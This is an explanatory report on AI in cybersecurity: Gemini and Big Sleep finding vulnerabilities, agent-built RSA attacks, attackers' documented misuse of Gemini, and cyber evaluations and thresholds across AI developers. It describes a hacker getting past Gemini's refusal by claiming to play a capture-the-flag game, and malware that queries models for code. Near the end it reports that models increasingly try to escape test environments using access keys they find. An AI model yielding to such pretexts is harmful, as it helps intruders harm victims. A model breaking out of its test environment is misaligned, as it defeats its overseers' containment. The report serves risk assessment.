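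AI also helps fix vulnerabilities. Android Authority describes agents that draft patches, others that criticise the drafts and others that write tests. Google's system scans every code change within a day, and in May 2026 it stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities before they reached users. Engineers still review the proposed fixes, according to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026).

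A comparison on V8 alone shows much more clearly what Big Sleep contributes. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared it with Fuzzilli, a Google fuzzer built for JavaScript engines. From April to September 2026, both systems automatically searched new V8 code. Fuzzilli ran continuously, while Big Sleep ran once a day, reviewed the latest changes and wrote a test case for each flaw it reported.

| What Groß counted | Big Sleep | Fuzzilli |
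|---|---|---|
| All reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without duplicates | 45 | 37 |

The first two rows give opposite results. Many of Big Sleep's early reports concerned faulty settings with little effect on security, while many of Fuzzilli's were duplicates. The last row is the fairest comparison, and Groß calls it roughly a tie. The difference of eight could easily be due to chance.

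Even a tie with Fuzzilli is a large advance for Big Sleep. In 2024 the Big Sleep team thought that a fuzzer built for a particular target would probably do at least as well as its system. Fuzzilli is such a fuzzer and had been developed for years, but Big Sleep caught up with it within two years.

The two systems often found different flaws. Only 25% of the vulnerabilities in the bug reports overlapped, though this method tends to underestimate overlap, perhaps because developers fix some flaws that one system reports before the other can find them. In separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, the overlap was about 60%. On either estimate, using both systems is better than using one. Groß could not say which was cheaper per flaw, since nobody had tried to make Big Sleep efficient.

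### The flaw in hospital software

When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, it credited the model with finding a critical vulnerability in healthcare software that hospitals use worldwide. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information. According to Zorz, earlier frontier models had missed it.

Wiz, Google's cloud security company, was using Argon in a programme that scans critical public infrastructure and fixes dangerous weaknesses for free. People therefore chose the kind of target and ran the search. Google says Argon can find, confirm and patch critical flaws without human help, but it is unclear from the public account of this find whether the model did all three.

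Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had patched it. *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software* (Bruce, 2026) also notes that the vendor is unnamed. Keeping the name secret is sensible if hospitals are still exposed, but it prevents outsiders from checking how difficult the flaw was to find. The comparison with earlier models is also hard to interpret without knowing whether they had the same tools and as many attempts.

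### Cheaper attacks on 1,024-bit RSA

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published two results on an outdated form of RSA encryption that uses 1,024-bit keys. They concern the mathematics and computing behind an attack, not a mistake in one program.

The first involves digital signatures, which prove that a message or a piece of software comes from the holder of a secret key. In September, another group forged a signature without learning the key. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* describes that technique as practical against 1,024-bit keys. Two DeepMind agents then repeated the computation for the same key in 391 core-years, compared with 1,380 in the earlier experiment. A core-year is the work one processor core does in a year.

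Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, gives the fullest account. The agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code, ran 336 experiments and fixed their errors without manual debugging. The computation took 3.2 days on up to 300,000 cores, while the earlier experiment took five months. The agents' improvements can't explain most of that difference, because they reduced the work only 3.5-fold and the time fell almost 50-fold. More computers probably explain much of the rest.

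Most of the saving came from better code and organisation rather than a new way to break RSA. Before forging anything, the attacker must also get the signing device to process about four billion chosen requests, which would take 46 days at 1,000 requests a second. The September group had used a real security device, while DeepMind used a software simulation and a test problem known in advance.

The researchers estimated that a new method would be about 1,600 times faster than the previous algorithm for some common kinds of signature, but nobody has yet run the new method at a realistic size.

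The second result is a theoretical way to factor many keys, which means recovering the secret numbers behind them. One large preparatory computation would cost about as much as breaking a single key, C. Each key would then cost about C/30, so the total for n keys would be

C + nC/30

An attacker who wanted only one key would gain nothing. Breaking 30 keys would take 2C of computation instead of 30C, a 15-fold reduction. But the researchers estimate that C is between 500,000 and a million core-years, so even after the preparation, each key would take at least 16,000 core-years. Nobody has implemented the method.

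Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that the agents worked closely with cryptographers and that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. The US standards agency NIST had long since stopped allowing new signatures with 1,024-bit keys, though it still permits checks of old ones. The immediate danger is small, but the work shows that agents can carry out difficult attack engineering once experts have chosen the problem.

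### Why a weak test score did not rule out a real find

Google's progress looks quite different when judged by the real vulnerabilities found than by test scores. Google did not always name the model that found a vulnerability, so the table compares each discovery with the test results of Google's general models from about the same time.

| Date | Real find | Google's own tests |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | First SQLite flaw, by Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 solved almost none of the Hack the Box challenges |
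| July 2025 | CVE-2025-6965 | Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 1 of 13 Hack the Box challenges |
| August 2025 | List of 20 flaws in open-source software | Deep Think solved 3 of 13 |
| Early 2026 | 13-year-old Chrome flaw | Gemini 3 Pro had failed all 13 whole attacks |
| September 2026 | Flaw in hospital software, by Gemini 4 Argon | Argon solved all 12 whole attacks |

Part of the explanation is elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do through better tools, instructions and set-ups. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on buffer overflows rose from 2% to 99% with the same number of attempts and no further training. The Big Sleep team had worked on its system for more than a year before finding the SQLite flaw, whereas Google used a fairly simple harness for many of its danger tests.

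The tasks also differed. Hack the Box requires a long series of steps. In the SQLite search, the model had the source code and a recent change to compare it with, and it could stop once it had produced a crash. The SQLite search therefore suited a model that was good at reading code but poor at long plans.

A single find also shows little about reliability. It proves that Gemini 1.5 Pro could find such a flaw, but over many reviews even a very low success rate would be enough to produce one find, and the public rarely hears about the reviews that found nothing.

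Google initially used failed tests as evidence that a model lacked dangerous abilities. The SQLite find shows that a failed test does not reliably rule out an individual skill unless the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance. It does not show that Google was wrong about the overall danger, since one skill used by experts falls far short of Cyber Uplift Level 1.

Few attackers could have matched Project Zero's expertise in 2024. However, Naptime worked with different models, so its builders could switch to a better one without rebuilding the harness. An attacker with a good harness benefits from each new model release in the same way. Google's tests need to allow for this, ideally by including a harness made by specialists in vulnerability research.

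### From a flaw to an attack

A crash is usually enough for a defender, because it shows the developers what to fix. An attacker has to turn the crash into control over the program, often despite modern computers' protections against this. The attacker then has to make the exploit work on the target's version of the program, get it to the target, avoid detection, and finally steal or damage something.

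The 13-year-old Chrome flaw is a good example. Chrome runs web pages in a restricted part of the browser called a renderer. The flaw would have let an attacker who had already taken over the renderer trick the browser into reading files on the user's computer. It was useless to an attacker without a second flaw that gave control of the renderer.

Finding flaws is also usually only part of the cost of an attack. In Google's survey of past attacks, exploitation averaged less than a tenth of the total cost, though some of the work of finding flaws may fall under reconnaissance or weaponization. Many attacks use stolen passwords or known flaws and would benefit little from a model that finds new flaws.

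The gap between finding and exploiting vulnerabilities is narrowing, though. Kovacs (2026), in *Amazon*, reports that hackers linked to China used autonomous AI agents to find and then exploit a zero-day in MONAI Label, a medical imaging program. This is evidence about AI agents in general rather than Gemini. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, the analysis also found that AI-discovered flaws were more likely than others to let attackers run their own code on a computer remotely. That may partly reflect which programs people choose to search with AI, but such flaws are among the most useful to an intruder.

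Known flaws present a related problem. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that Google described the framework in November 2026 and said it worked without human involvement. A patch shows where the flaw was, and because Chrome's source code is public, attackers can study a fix before users have installed it. Google calls this period the patch gap and is trying to shorten it. If Google needs 10 days to get a fix to most users and an attacker needs 20 days to write an exploit, most users have the fix before the exploit is ready. If AI cuts the attacker's work to one day, many of them are exposed for more than a week.

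## What attackers have done with Gemini

Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, has reported on attackers' use of Gemini since January 2025. At first, attackers mostly used the model for research and help with code. By late 2026 some were running AI agents that carried out several stages of an attack, though little of the published evidence ties the most advanced cases to Gemini.

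### Research and coding help in 2024

For Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), analysts searched the Gemini web app's users for government-backed hacking groups they already tracked, then examined those groups' prompts. The findings cover 2024, according to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*.

Groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini. China backed more than 20 of the groups, Iran more than ten, North Korea nine and Russia three. The Iranian groups used Gemini most, and one of them, APT42, accounted for over 30% of their use. The requests covered every stage of an attack:

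| Stage | Typical requests |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Background on defence experts, companies and military organisations |
| Weaponization | Rewriting public malware in another programming language |
| Delivery | Phishing methods and text tailored to a US defence organisation |
| Exploitation | Explanations of publicly known vulnerabilities |
| Installation | Installing software unnoticed across a network |
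| Command and control | Managing Windows computers remotely |
| Actions on objectives | Extracting emails and uploading large files |

Much of what attackers did with Gemini looked like ordinary office work. Google compared the Chinese groups to IT administrators trying to save time. North Korean hackers used it to draft cover letters, probably to help other North Koreans get jobs at Western companies under false identities.

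Google concluded that generative AI let attackers work "faster and at higher volume" but had not given them new capabilities. The jailbreak attempts it saw were crude and unsuccessful. One group pasted in a publicly available jailbreak, asked for a denial-of-service program, got a refusal and gave up.

The lack of new capabilities offers limited reassurance, because the standard Google adopted for Cyber Uplift Level 1 that February concerned the cost of attacks. A model can make attacks much cheaper without giving attackers a new technique. Google did not estimate how much faster the attackers had become.

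### Malware that calls a language model

Malware normally contains all its instructions. In 2025 Google began finding malware that queried a language model for some of its code or commands while running. Security software that looks for known pieces of code has more trouble detecting a program whose code keeps changing.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) lists five malware families with new AI features. Google had seen three in real operations and considered the other two experimental. Two of the five appear below, along with two more from the February and May 2026 editions.

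| Malware | Model it called | Who was behind it, according to Google | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX (found June 2025) | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Unknown, though file names suggested criminals | Experimental, unable to break into a device |
| PROMPTSTEAL (found June 2025) | Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model | APT28, backed by the Russian government | Used against Ukraine |
| HONESTCUE (found September 2025) | Gemini | Unknown, probably one person or a small group | Probably a proof of concept |
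| PROMPTSPY (analysed May 2026) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | No group named | Google disabled the attacker's accounts and other resources, and found no infected apps in its store |

One variant of PROMPTFLUX prompted Gemini to rewrite the whole program every hour. In another, the author had switched off the function that would have installed the new code. PROMPTSPY, which runs on Android phones, sends Gemini a description of the screen, and Gemini returns where to tap or swipe.

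PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation. It used the model to generate commands for copying documents and collecting information about the computer. A competent programmer could have written those commands in advance, so the model probably did not enable the malware to steal anything more, though it may have made the malware harder to recognise.

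HONESTCUE shows why this kind of misuse is difficult to block. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) for February reports that HONESTCUE prompted Gemini to write a short program that downloads a file and runs it. Legitimate installers do the same, and the prompt didn't mention an attack.

### From prompts to real campaigns

Some attackers also learned to get around Gemini's refusals. In a case from the November 2025 edition, a hacker linked to China asked Gemini for vulnerabilities on a system they had already broken into, and Gemini refused. The hacker then claimed to be playing in a capture-the-flag competition, and Gemini gave information that could help exploit the system. The claim worked because players in these competitions need much of the same help as intruders.

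TEMP.Zagros, an Iran-backed group, posed as a student and gave Gemini a script to work on. The script contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign.

The February 2026 edition describes the clearest link between prompts and an attack. An unidentified group that Google calls UNC6418 used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials, and shortly afterwards targeted all of those accounts in a phishing campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defence sector. The link is weaker for Temp.HEX, a group based in China that researched people in Pakistan and later attacked similar targets there. Google did not see it attack the people it had researched.

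These cases show that attackers used Gemini's answers in real operations, but not that the operations would have failed without them. UNC6418 might have found the same addresses with a search engine. In the same edition, Google wrote that government-backed groups had not yet achieved "breakthrough capabilities".

Google was more certain about some attributions than others. It said without qualification that the Iranian government backs APT42, called some activity "likely" the work of the Chinese group APT41, and only "suspected" a link to China in several other cases. These judgements rely partly on technical signals that only Google can see, so outsiders can't easily check them.

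### The first zero-day exploit credited to AI

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. Google said criminals planned to use it against many targets at once. The exploit let an intruder with a valid password skip the second login check in a popular web-based administration tool. Google worked with the tool's developer and thought it might have stopped the attack before it began.

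Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped find and exploit the flaw, based on the exploit code's textbook formatting, long explanatory comments and invented severity score. Google did not believe the model was Gemini.

That is good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code. Google also pointed out that the flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, a kind that language models are good at spotting and fuzzers usually miss. But human researchers find such mistakes too. The MONAI Label intrusion is a clearer case of AI finding a flaw, because AI agents carried out both the discovery and the exploitation.

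Google may also have missed earlier cases. An attacker who deleted the comments and the invented score would have removed much of the evidence.

### Agents that carry out several stages

The May edition also described larger-scale use of AI by APT45, a North Korean group that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check that exploits for them worked. Google thought this would have been impractical without AI.

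In the next edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in September, the emphasis moved to agents. CyberInsider reports that a financially motivated attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and gave an AI coding chatbot a prompt and a set of agent instructions. In under six hours, the attacker built and launched a large campaign to steal login details. SecurityWeek identifies the attacker as TeamPCP, a criminal group.

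How much time AI saved by cutting the work to six hours depends on how long it would otherwise have taken. If a skilled team would have needed 60 hours, AI made the work ten times faster, but it saved only a third of the time if the team could have adapted an existing phishing kit in nine hours.

In November Google declared that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, describes three systems:

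- exploit_agent, the framework that turns security patches into exploits. Google found it on an exposed server alongside data stolen from victims. Its operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.
- CAIRN, which attackers used in intrusions against organisations that included some in the US aerospace sector.
- A tool based on a system called PentAGI, which scanned organisations across Asia for weaknesses.

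Google did not disclose how many organisations exploit_agent had successfully attacked. Although Google described such attacks as "autonomous", it placed the threat at "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved (Mancini, 2026, *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'*). In April, Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) had likewise found that a person was typically still involved.

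John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said that attackers were still mostly targeting "known, unfixed issues", but much faster and on a larger scale. This activity is close to what Cyber Autonomy Level 1 covered before Google removed it.

### What the record leaves out

Google can read prompts sent to Gemini but not those sent to a competitor's model or to one running on an attacker's own computer. Russian groups hardly used Gemini in 2024, and Google suggested that they might be avoiding Western services, using Russian models or running models themselves. APT28's use of Qwen the following year fits that explanation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of its Claude models in operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

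The most careful attackers may be the hardest to detect. TEMP.Zagros's mistake showed other groups the risk of using a service that Google monitors, and some groups now hide their use. UNC5673, a Chinese group, used software that pools accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models, which makes it harder for any one company to see everything an attacker is doing.

Counts of misuse also depend on how well Google detects it. If attackers used Gemini in 1,000 operations a year, and Google detected 5% of them one year and 15% the next, the recorded number would triple from 50 to 150 even though misuse hadn't changed. If attackers got better at disguising their use, the count could fall without any drop in misuse. Google has also widened its search. The January 2025 findings on Gemini came from the web application, whereas the 2026 editions also drew on Mandiant's investigations of break-ins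 and covered other companies' models.

A blocked request shows what an attacker wanted but isn't evidence of uplift. An answered request doesn't prove uplift either, because Gemini often gave information that was easy to find elsewhere. Gemini may also give attackers real help by answering harmless-looking requests, like HONESTCUE's, that a count of malicious prompts would miss.

Figures from outside Google have similar problems. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% from 2024 to 2025, mostly using existing techniques. If that category includes every attack by a group known to use AI, the count would rise whenever another group adopted AI, even if the total number of attacks stayed the same. The figure would be even less informative if, as Hultquist says in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat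 actors are using AI*, "all threat actors are using AI in some capacity".

### Whether misuse grew with the test scores

Attackers' recorded use of AI became more ambitious as Gemini's scores rose.

| Period | Recorded use by attackers | Google's test results from about that time |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Research, translation and coding help | Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 attack-chain challenges |
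| Mid-2025 | Experimental malware that called Gemini | Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of 12 hard key skills challenges |
| Late 2025 | Phishing of accounts that attackers had researched with Gemini | Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges but no whole attacks |
| May 2026 | Zero-day exploit credited to another model | No scores published for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| September to November 2026 | Agents that carried out several stages | Gemini 4 Argon solved all 12 whole attacks |

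It is much less clear whether the amount of misuse grew. Google's reports don't give consistent counts of prompts, accounts or victims over time, and the later reports mostly describe selected cases.

The table is also weak evidence that the scores predict harm. Almost anything about AI that grew between 2024 and 2026 would correlate with the scores, including the number of people who use it. The malware that called Gemini used small models, and PROMPTFLUX used one from a generation that had done poorly in Google's tests. Argon can explain little of the autumn activity because it went on general release only on 13 October, about a month before Google published its warning on 16 November.

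The benchmark also doesn't test much of what attackers wanted from Gemini. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved only about 11% of the benchmark's reconnaissance challenges, yet reconnaissance was one of attackers' main uses of Gemini in 2024. This is probably because CTF challenges test whether a model can explore computers and networks, while many attackers wanted information about people and organisations, which a model can help with even if it can't hack.

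A better test of whether benchmark scores predict harm would compare attacks that rely on different skills. Suppose a new model scores much higher than its predecessor on tool development but no higher on reconnaissance. If successful attacks in which criminals used the model to build tools then rose from 10 to 30 a year, while those in which they used it for reconnaissance rose only from 10 to 12, that would be evidence that scores predict harm. If both rose to 30, wider use of AI would be a simpler explanation. The evidence would also be stronger if attackers moved to higher-scoring models and succeeded more often with them than similar attackers did with older ones.

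A link between test scores and harm would look less likely if attackers did just as well with old, low-scoring models, or if harm grew fastest in skills where scores had barely changed. If scores rose but harm did not, the result would be harder to interpret, because scores might not predict harm or Google's safeguards might be working. Researchers could partly separate these explanations by studying open-weight models with similar scores, since attackers can remove those models' safeguards.

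Nobody outside Google can make this comparison for Gemini yet, because Google did not publish Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for each skill, and its misuse reports rarely show whether an attack succeeded or how much work Gemini saved the attacker.

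## Outside tests and other developers' cyber thresholds

Outside groups have tested the hacking ability of several Gemini models, but the public knows their findings mainly from Google's short summaries. More detailed outside results exist for models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies also flagged or restricted a model over its cyber abilities in 2026, each using its own standard.

### What Google's outside testers found

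For Gemini 3 Pro, Google picked specialist groups and let them set their own methods. The cyber testers built tasks around situations where a model might help an attacker, loosely following ATT&CK and a similar catalogue, the Unified Kill Chain. According to Google, the model was faster than people at some well-defined tasks, such as using standard tools and basic reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). It did better on easy tasks than on hard ones.

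The comparison with people is the most useful part, because Google gave no human times for its own challenges. But "faster" could mean 10% faster or 50 times faster. The benefit also depends on how much of an attack consists of these tasks.

Google's cybersecurity team judged the outside testers' findings consistent with its own tests. This agreement adds little support, because almost any set of scores would be consistent with a finding that the model did worse on harder tasks. The outside testers also used a slightly earlier version of the model, though Google's general tests found no material difference between the two versions.

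Google disclosed less about its outside cyber tests than about those in other risk areas. For cyber, it gave no tester names, scores or number of tasks. It reported that the testers for harmful manipulation used about 75,000 prompts, and it named Panoplia Laboratories, which ran a laboratory trial on biological threats. A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter argued that named testers could at least confirm the basic facts on release day, even if their full reports took longer. Other developers have named their outside testers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of what companies test and disclose, lists an outside assessment by Pattern Labs for one of Google's competitors.

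Google had disclosed even less at first about Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to a timeline by PauseAI, the model card of 16 April 2025 did not mention outside testing. On 28 April, Google added a mention of "third party external testers" but did not name them. By October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had a section of about a page on outside cyber testing.

### Scores that Google did not publish

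The UK government's AI Security Institute could provide independent scores, but its main public accounts of AI hacking do not show how Gemini performed. Fortune reported that Google had given the institute generations of Gemini before 2.5 Pro, and Google later said that the institute had examined Gemini 2.5 as well.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 systems released up to October 2025, and deliberately avoids comparing specific models or developers. It estimates that in early 2023 the best models could complete alone cyber tasks that would take a human expert under ten minutes, rising to over an hour by mid-2025. These figures don't show whether Gemini was among the best models at either date.

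The institute did name models in April 2026, when it published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It compared nine models, all made by Anthropic or OpenAI, on a simulated company network.

Public benchmarks have not filled the gap. The Frontier Model Forum listed nine that its members had cited by February 2026. It listed Google DeepMind as citing only one, SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, not hacking. Amazon, Anthropic and Meta had cited Cybench, a set of CTF challenges. Google has since published scores on security benchmarks such as CyberGym, which Anthropic has also used, but Google measured its scores itself. The Forum warns that developers give their models different tools and prompts, so even scores on the same test may not be comparable.

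For OpenAI's models there are detailed results from Irregular, the testing company formerly called Pattern Labs, which supplied the challenges for Google's first attack-chain test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
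| FrontierCyber, elite | None solved | None solved |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

FrontierCyber tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. CyScenarioBench tests whether they can carry out whole attacks and recover from their mistakes. Both models did better on the hard FrontierCyber challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty grades are only a rough guide.

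Irregular reports Astra's average success rate, 59%, while Google counts an attack as solved after a single success, so Astra's result can't be compared directly with Gemini 4 Argon's perfect score on Google's 12 simulated attacks. A model that succeeded 59% of the time on each of the 12 attacks would almost certainly solve them all within ten attempts at each, but one that succeeded only 5% of the time would still have about a 77% chance of solving them all with 75 attempts at each. Argon could therefore be better or much worse than Astra at such attacks.

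### Test networks without defenders

The AI Security Institute tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in three of its ten attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with an average of 16 steps and never completed the attack.

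Counting steps gives models credit for partial progress, which Google's whole-attack scores do not. But some steps matter far more than others, and a model can get stuck early for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, focused on industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came first. The failure is therefore weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

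The largest limitation is that nobody was defending the network. It had no active defenders or defensive software, and the models lost nothing by setting off alarms. Suppose that at each of the 32 steps, defenders had some fixed chance of noticing the intruder and ending the attack. Mythos Preview's 30% success rate would then fall as follows:

| Chance of being stopped at each step | Chance of never being stopped | Overall success rate |
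|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72% | 22% |
| 2% | 52% | 16% |
| 5% | 19% | 6% |
| 10% | 3% | 1% |

Even moderately alert defenders could make a large difference, because a long attack gives them many chances to detect it. But the models had no reason to avoid detection in this test. A model trying to stay hidden might set off fewer alarms, though it would probably need more time.

Undefended networks are still useful test targets because many real organisations have nobody watching for intruders. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them. This ability is close to what Google's former Cyber Autonomy Level 1 described.

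The institute expected undefended networks to become too easy to show differences between the strongest models. It planned new networks with hardened computers, monitoring and defenders who respond during the attack.

### What the companies' danger levels share

The Frontier Model Forum compared its members' cyber thresholds as they stood in January 2026. Most cover models that significantly help people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, models that carry out whole attacks alone, or both. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days as a major warning sign, and several mention well-protected targets.

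| Developer | What the cyber levels cover, in brief |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Help for a moderately skilled person to find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation, beyond what other public tools offer |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at a severe scale |
| Meta | Three outcomes, including the automated takeover of a well-protected company network |
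| Microsoft | Four levels, the highest of which includes helping experts attack hardened targets in new ways |
| OpenAI | Two levels, "High" and "Critical", both of which can be met by automating attacks or by finding and exploiting flaws |

Unlike the other developers' levels, Google's mentions neither amateurs nor automation in its current wording, so it can include highly skilled attackers. The Forum notes that most companies' levels leave out these attackers, who may be able to do the most harm. But no single event would show that a model had reached Google's level, whereas testers could try to produce the network takeover in Meta's.

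The companies also use different baselines. Amazon measures what a model adds beyond other publicly available tools, while Google compares it with a world without generative AI. If a competitor had already released an equally capable model, a new model might add nothing by Amazon's standard but still reach Google's level.

Many of the definitions depend on words such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Forum acknowledges that developers must judge for themselves what these words mean, which makes it difficult to compare companies consistently.

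### Argon, Astra and Mythos Preview

| Model | Company's decision | Published evidence | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Restricted in April 2026 | Outside tests by the AI Security Institute, including three complete network takeovers | Access only for selected organisations, to secure their software |
| GPT-6 Astra | Meets OpenAI's "Critical" level | OpenAI's own evaluations, and outside tests by Irregular | Stronger safeguards during development and before release |
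| Gemini 4 Argon | Google "cannot rule out" Cyber Uplift Level 1 | All 12 of Google's simulated attacks solved | A safety case, early access for vetted defenders, then general release with guardrails |

A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI first wrote that it could not rule out that Astra met this threshold. It later wrote, as quoted by OODA Loop, that "we now believe" the model does.

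Irregular's results are consistent with that conclusion but don't prove it. Astra could find unknown flaws in real systems, but it solved none of the elite challenges. These two findings are compatible because Irregular's difficulty grades are not OpenAI's severity levels, and a model can reach "Critical" by either route.

The rating required OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards while it was still developing Astra. Google's Framework requires safeguards against misuse only for external releases. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI also refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers risky.

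In the table, "meets" for Astra and "cannot rule out" for Argon describe how sure each company is about a different standard, so they don't show which model is more dangerous. Neither standard is stricter in every case. A model that could write exploits for hardened systems would meet OpenAI's "Critical" level even if defenders fixed the flaws before anyone used them. A model that couldn't write such exploits would fall short of "Critical", but it could reach Google's level if it let thousands of criminals attack hospitals through old, unpatched flaws, because the harm would be severe.

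Anthropic's restriction is even harder to rank because it was a decision about who could use the model. A cautious company might restrict a model that another would release with safeguards. The decision therefore reflects Anthropic's confidence in its safeguards and its tolerance for risk as well as the model's ability.

### A test that could compare them

Models need to be compared on the same tasks, but suitable tasks quickly become too easy. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (July 2026), David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said the company's AI agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025 the company considered those benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless".

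Slater has a commercial interest in this view, since Armadin sells attack simulations. Armadin's agents also had extra training and help from human experts, so their scores do not show that an ordinary user could do as well. But Google had found the same thing with its older CTF suites, and Argon has now saturated the whole-attack set. The elite FrontierCyber challenges suggest that testers can still write tasks too hard for current models, but doing so every few months is difficult.

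More realistic tests also carry a new risk, because a network with real connections gives models more ways to break out of the test environment. According to Slater, models increasingly try to do this, sometimes by using access keys they find there.

The easiest shared test would be for Irregular to run Argon on CyScenarioBench, where Astra already has a score. A more informative test would use a defended network like those the AI Security Institute has planned. Every model would need the same computing budget, because Mythos Preview kept improving up to the institute's limit of 100 million tokens. Each developer could supply its best harness, and the testers would turn the guardrails off. They would publish the share of attempts that succeeded, the steps completed, the alarms set off and the cost.

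That would rank the models' abilities, but the danger to the public also depends on how well the guardrails work. Anthropic said in July 2026 that it was developing a standard jailbreak benchmark with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others, which would measure how much harm a jailbreak makes possible. The US government was preparing a process for testing the cyber abilities of leading models, with a deadline of 1 August. It could test Argon, Astra and Anthropic's models on the same tasks, but Axios describes the process as classified, so the public may never see the scores.
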